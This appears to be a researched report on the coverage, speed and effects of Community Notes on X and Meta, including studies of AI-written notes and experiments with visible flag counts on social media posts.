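NewsGuard reported that X had failed to flag 93.1 percent of the false claims. AFP's news report gives no total, but 13 posts had notes, which implies a sample of about 188. The report also doesn't explain how NewsGuard found the posts. If NewsGuard looked for widely shared partisan claims, it sampled the kind of post the algorithm handles worst. AFP also has a disclosed interest, because it works in Meta's paid fact-checking programme outside the United States.

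The samples differ too much to show that coverage on X fell between 2024 and 2026. None is a random sample of false posts, and professionals tend to choose claims that matter politically. Even so, all three sources found that most posts had no note, and their interests are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Coverage of false election posts on X is probably low, though the exact figure is uncertain.

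Meta's version, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also requires agreement between contributors who normally disagree, according to University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*. Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did with professional fact-checkers, and that its programme needs time. Its claim about labelling and the 3 percent figure can both be true if contributors write about different posts from the ones AFP checks.

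A second check suggests that they do. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examines 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms. An AI model classified about a quarter of them as political. Many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of corrections, but some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to label.

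Notes are also slow. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that human-written notes that got a verdict took a median of 6.3 hours to get it. Nudo and colleagues cite an average delay of more than 24 hours before notes appear. Tokita and colleagues' results suggest that many of the people likely to believe a false story will already have seen it by then.

### Effects of a displayed note

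Once a note appears, it reduces sharing. Twitter tested this during ordinary use by showing notes to some randomly chosen users and hiding them from others. Wojcik and colleagues report that people who saw the notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts. Twitter was testing its own product, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything other than the notes.

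Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job* reports that Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, has cited research showing larger effects. In that research, posts with a note were 60 percent less likely to be shared, and authors deleted their posts 80 percent more often. The effect on a whole post can exceed the effect on one reader because each person who decides not to share the post also keeps it from others. But posts that receive notes differ from posts that don't, and interest in any post fades with time, so comparisons outside an experiment need more care.

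Effective notes may still make little difference to false news overall. An earlier study by Chuai, Pröllochs and others has its result as its title, *The Roll-Out of Community Notes Did Not Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on Twitter* (2023). If notes appeared on 7 percent of false posts, half of each post's shares happened before its note arrived, and the note reduced later sharing by 30 percent, total sharing of false posts would fall by only about 1 percent (0.07 × 0.5 × 0.3). With a 60 percent reduction per note, it would fall by about 2 percent.

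Under these assumptions, doubling coverage would help as much as doubling the effect of each note, and coverage has far more room to improve. Patchy coverage could also do some harm if readers assume that a post without a note is true, a risk that Danenberg and Fudenberg warn about for fact-checks in general.

### Notes written by AI

AI can write corrections to false posts when the people who see them don't. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by mid-November one bot had published 1,143 notes, more than any other contributor. Indicator later reported that eight bots were writing half of X's notes.

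R Street's study covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all notes. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Among notes that got a verdict, 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human notes succeeded. R Street, a think tank that presents X's model as an alternative to regulation, concludes that AI writers outperform people.

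The AI and human notes were about different posts, which weakens the comparison. AI writers can write notes only on posts where enough users have requested one, while humans can write about any post they see. Posts that many people have questioned may be easier to correct.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes more directly by running their own AI writer for three months. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether there was enough, and wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human users wrote 1,332 notes on posts from the same set. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result.

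Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI note, and the human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When the researchers kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters also more often described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced.

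On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. An AI note can therefore have a higher average rating than a human one even if its rating is barely higher among the side whose agreement it may need.

Better writing doesn't remove this need for agreement. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms and approved its drafts herself. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count against a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. People and AI writers both submitted notes, but none passed the rating process. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* explains that the evidence was clear. It included county records and the Associated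 Press's account of how its results feed worked, and a federal prosecutor had looked into the claim and found nothing.

DiResta also found that many government websites block automated visitors, so her bot often had to wait for a journalist to publish the same facts. When a rumour is breaking, somebody with direct knowledge has to establish what happened before an AI can explain it.

Readers may also see a proposed note before raters have rejected it. In an article on AI fact-checkers, Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a news clip of crowds in Boston to 2017. The note never passed, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

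AI writers have moved some of the note writing from many volunteers to a few operators. Indicator described these operators as hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta reports that X runs the six bots that now dominate. Human raters still decide which notes appear, which limits what X can do with its bots, but whoever runs the bots influences which posts get a draft note.

AI writers also depend on users to request notes, so who flags a post matters even before a note is written. Chuai and colleagues cite research in which requests disproportionately concerned posts by Democrats, while contributors more often wrote notes on posts by Republicans. If nobody in Anna's circle requests a note on the meter story, no AI will write one, even if it could explain the clock crystals well.

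### Making flags visible

An ordinary report button hides flags from other users. In *Platform Design to Curb Misinformation*, Sharma, Agarwal and Barua tested a design that shows everyone how many people have flagged a post. They recruited 1,458 Americans to use an imitation of Facebook with true and false posts about politics, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Each post displayed randomly chosen numbers of flags and shares, and sometimes a friend's name beside them. Participants could share the post, flag it or do nothing.

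When a post had 1,800 to 2,000 flags instead of five or fewer, participants' odds of sharing it were 19 percent lower and their odds of flagging it were 36 percent higher. The lower odds of sharing correspond to a fall in the sharing rate from roughly 28 to 24 percent. Flags reduced sharing mainly among people who knew little about the subject. They also reduced sharing among people whose beliefs the post suited. A high share count, by contrast, made people less likely to flag a post.

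Across all posts, participants' odds of flagging were about 41 percent lower if a post suited their beliefs, which contradicts the researchers' statement that beliefs did not influence flagging. They based that statement on a smaller analysis of posts without any flags, which found no significant difference between true and false posts in how much beliefs mattered. This result doesn't rule out an effect of beliefs on the flagging of false posts. The estimated reluctance to flag posts that suited participants' beliefs was larger when the posts were false, although the estimate is very imprecise.

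Another experiment found similar effects on what people said they would do. The ASCO Post's *Social Cue Prompts Reduce Sharing of Cancer Treatment Misinformation* describes how 1,051 American adults saw false posts about cancer cures on an invented platform. Some also saw each post's flag count and a policy of reviewing posts that received enough flags. According to Scimex's *Social media flagging could limit cancer misinformation spread*, people who saw both were more willing to flag the posts and less willing to share them.

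In both experiments the researchers supplied the flags, but in practice collecting them is the hardest part. Among Anna's friends, the meter story might collect two flags rather than 2,000, and a visible count of two could reassure people. Sharma and colleagues also put high counts on true posts as often as on false ones, so their main result is that flags discourage sharing whether or not the flags are correct. In Coscia and Rossi's simulation, accurate news from popular sources attracts most of the flags, so visible counts would discourage people from sharing it.

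Early flags would also attract more flags, as a false first vote raised the scores of comments in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. A group that wanted to bury Ben's correction would need to organise only the first few hundred flags. A platform could reduce this risk by hiding the count until people who usually disagree had both flagged the post, but neither experiment tested such a rule.
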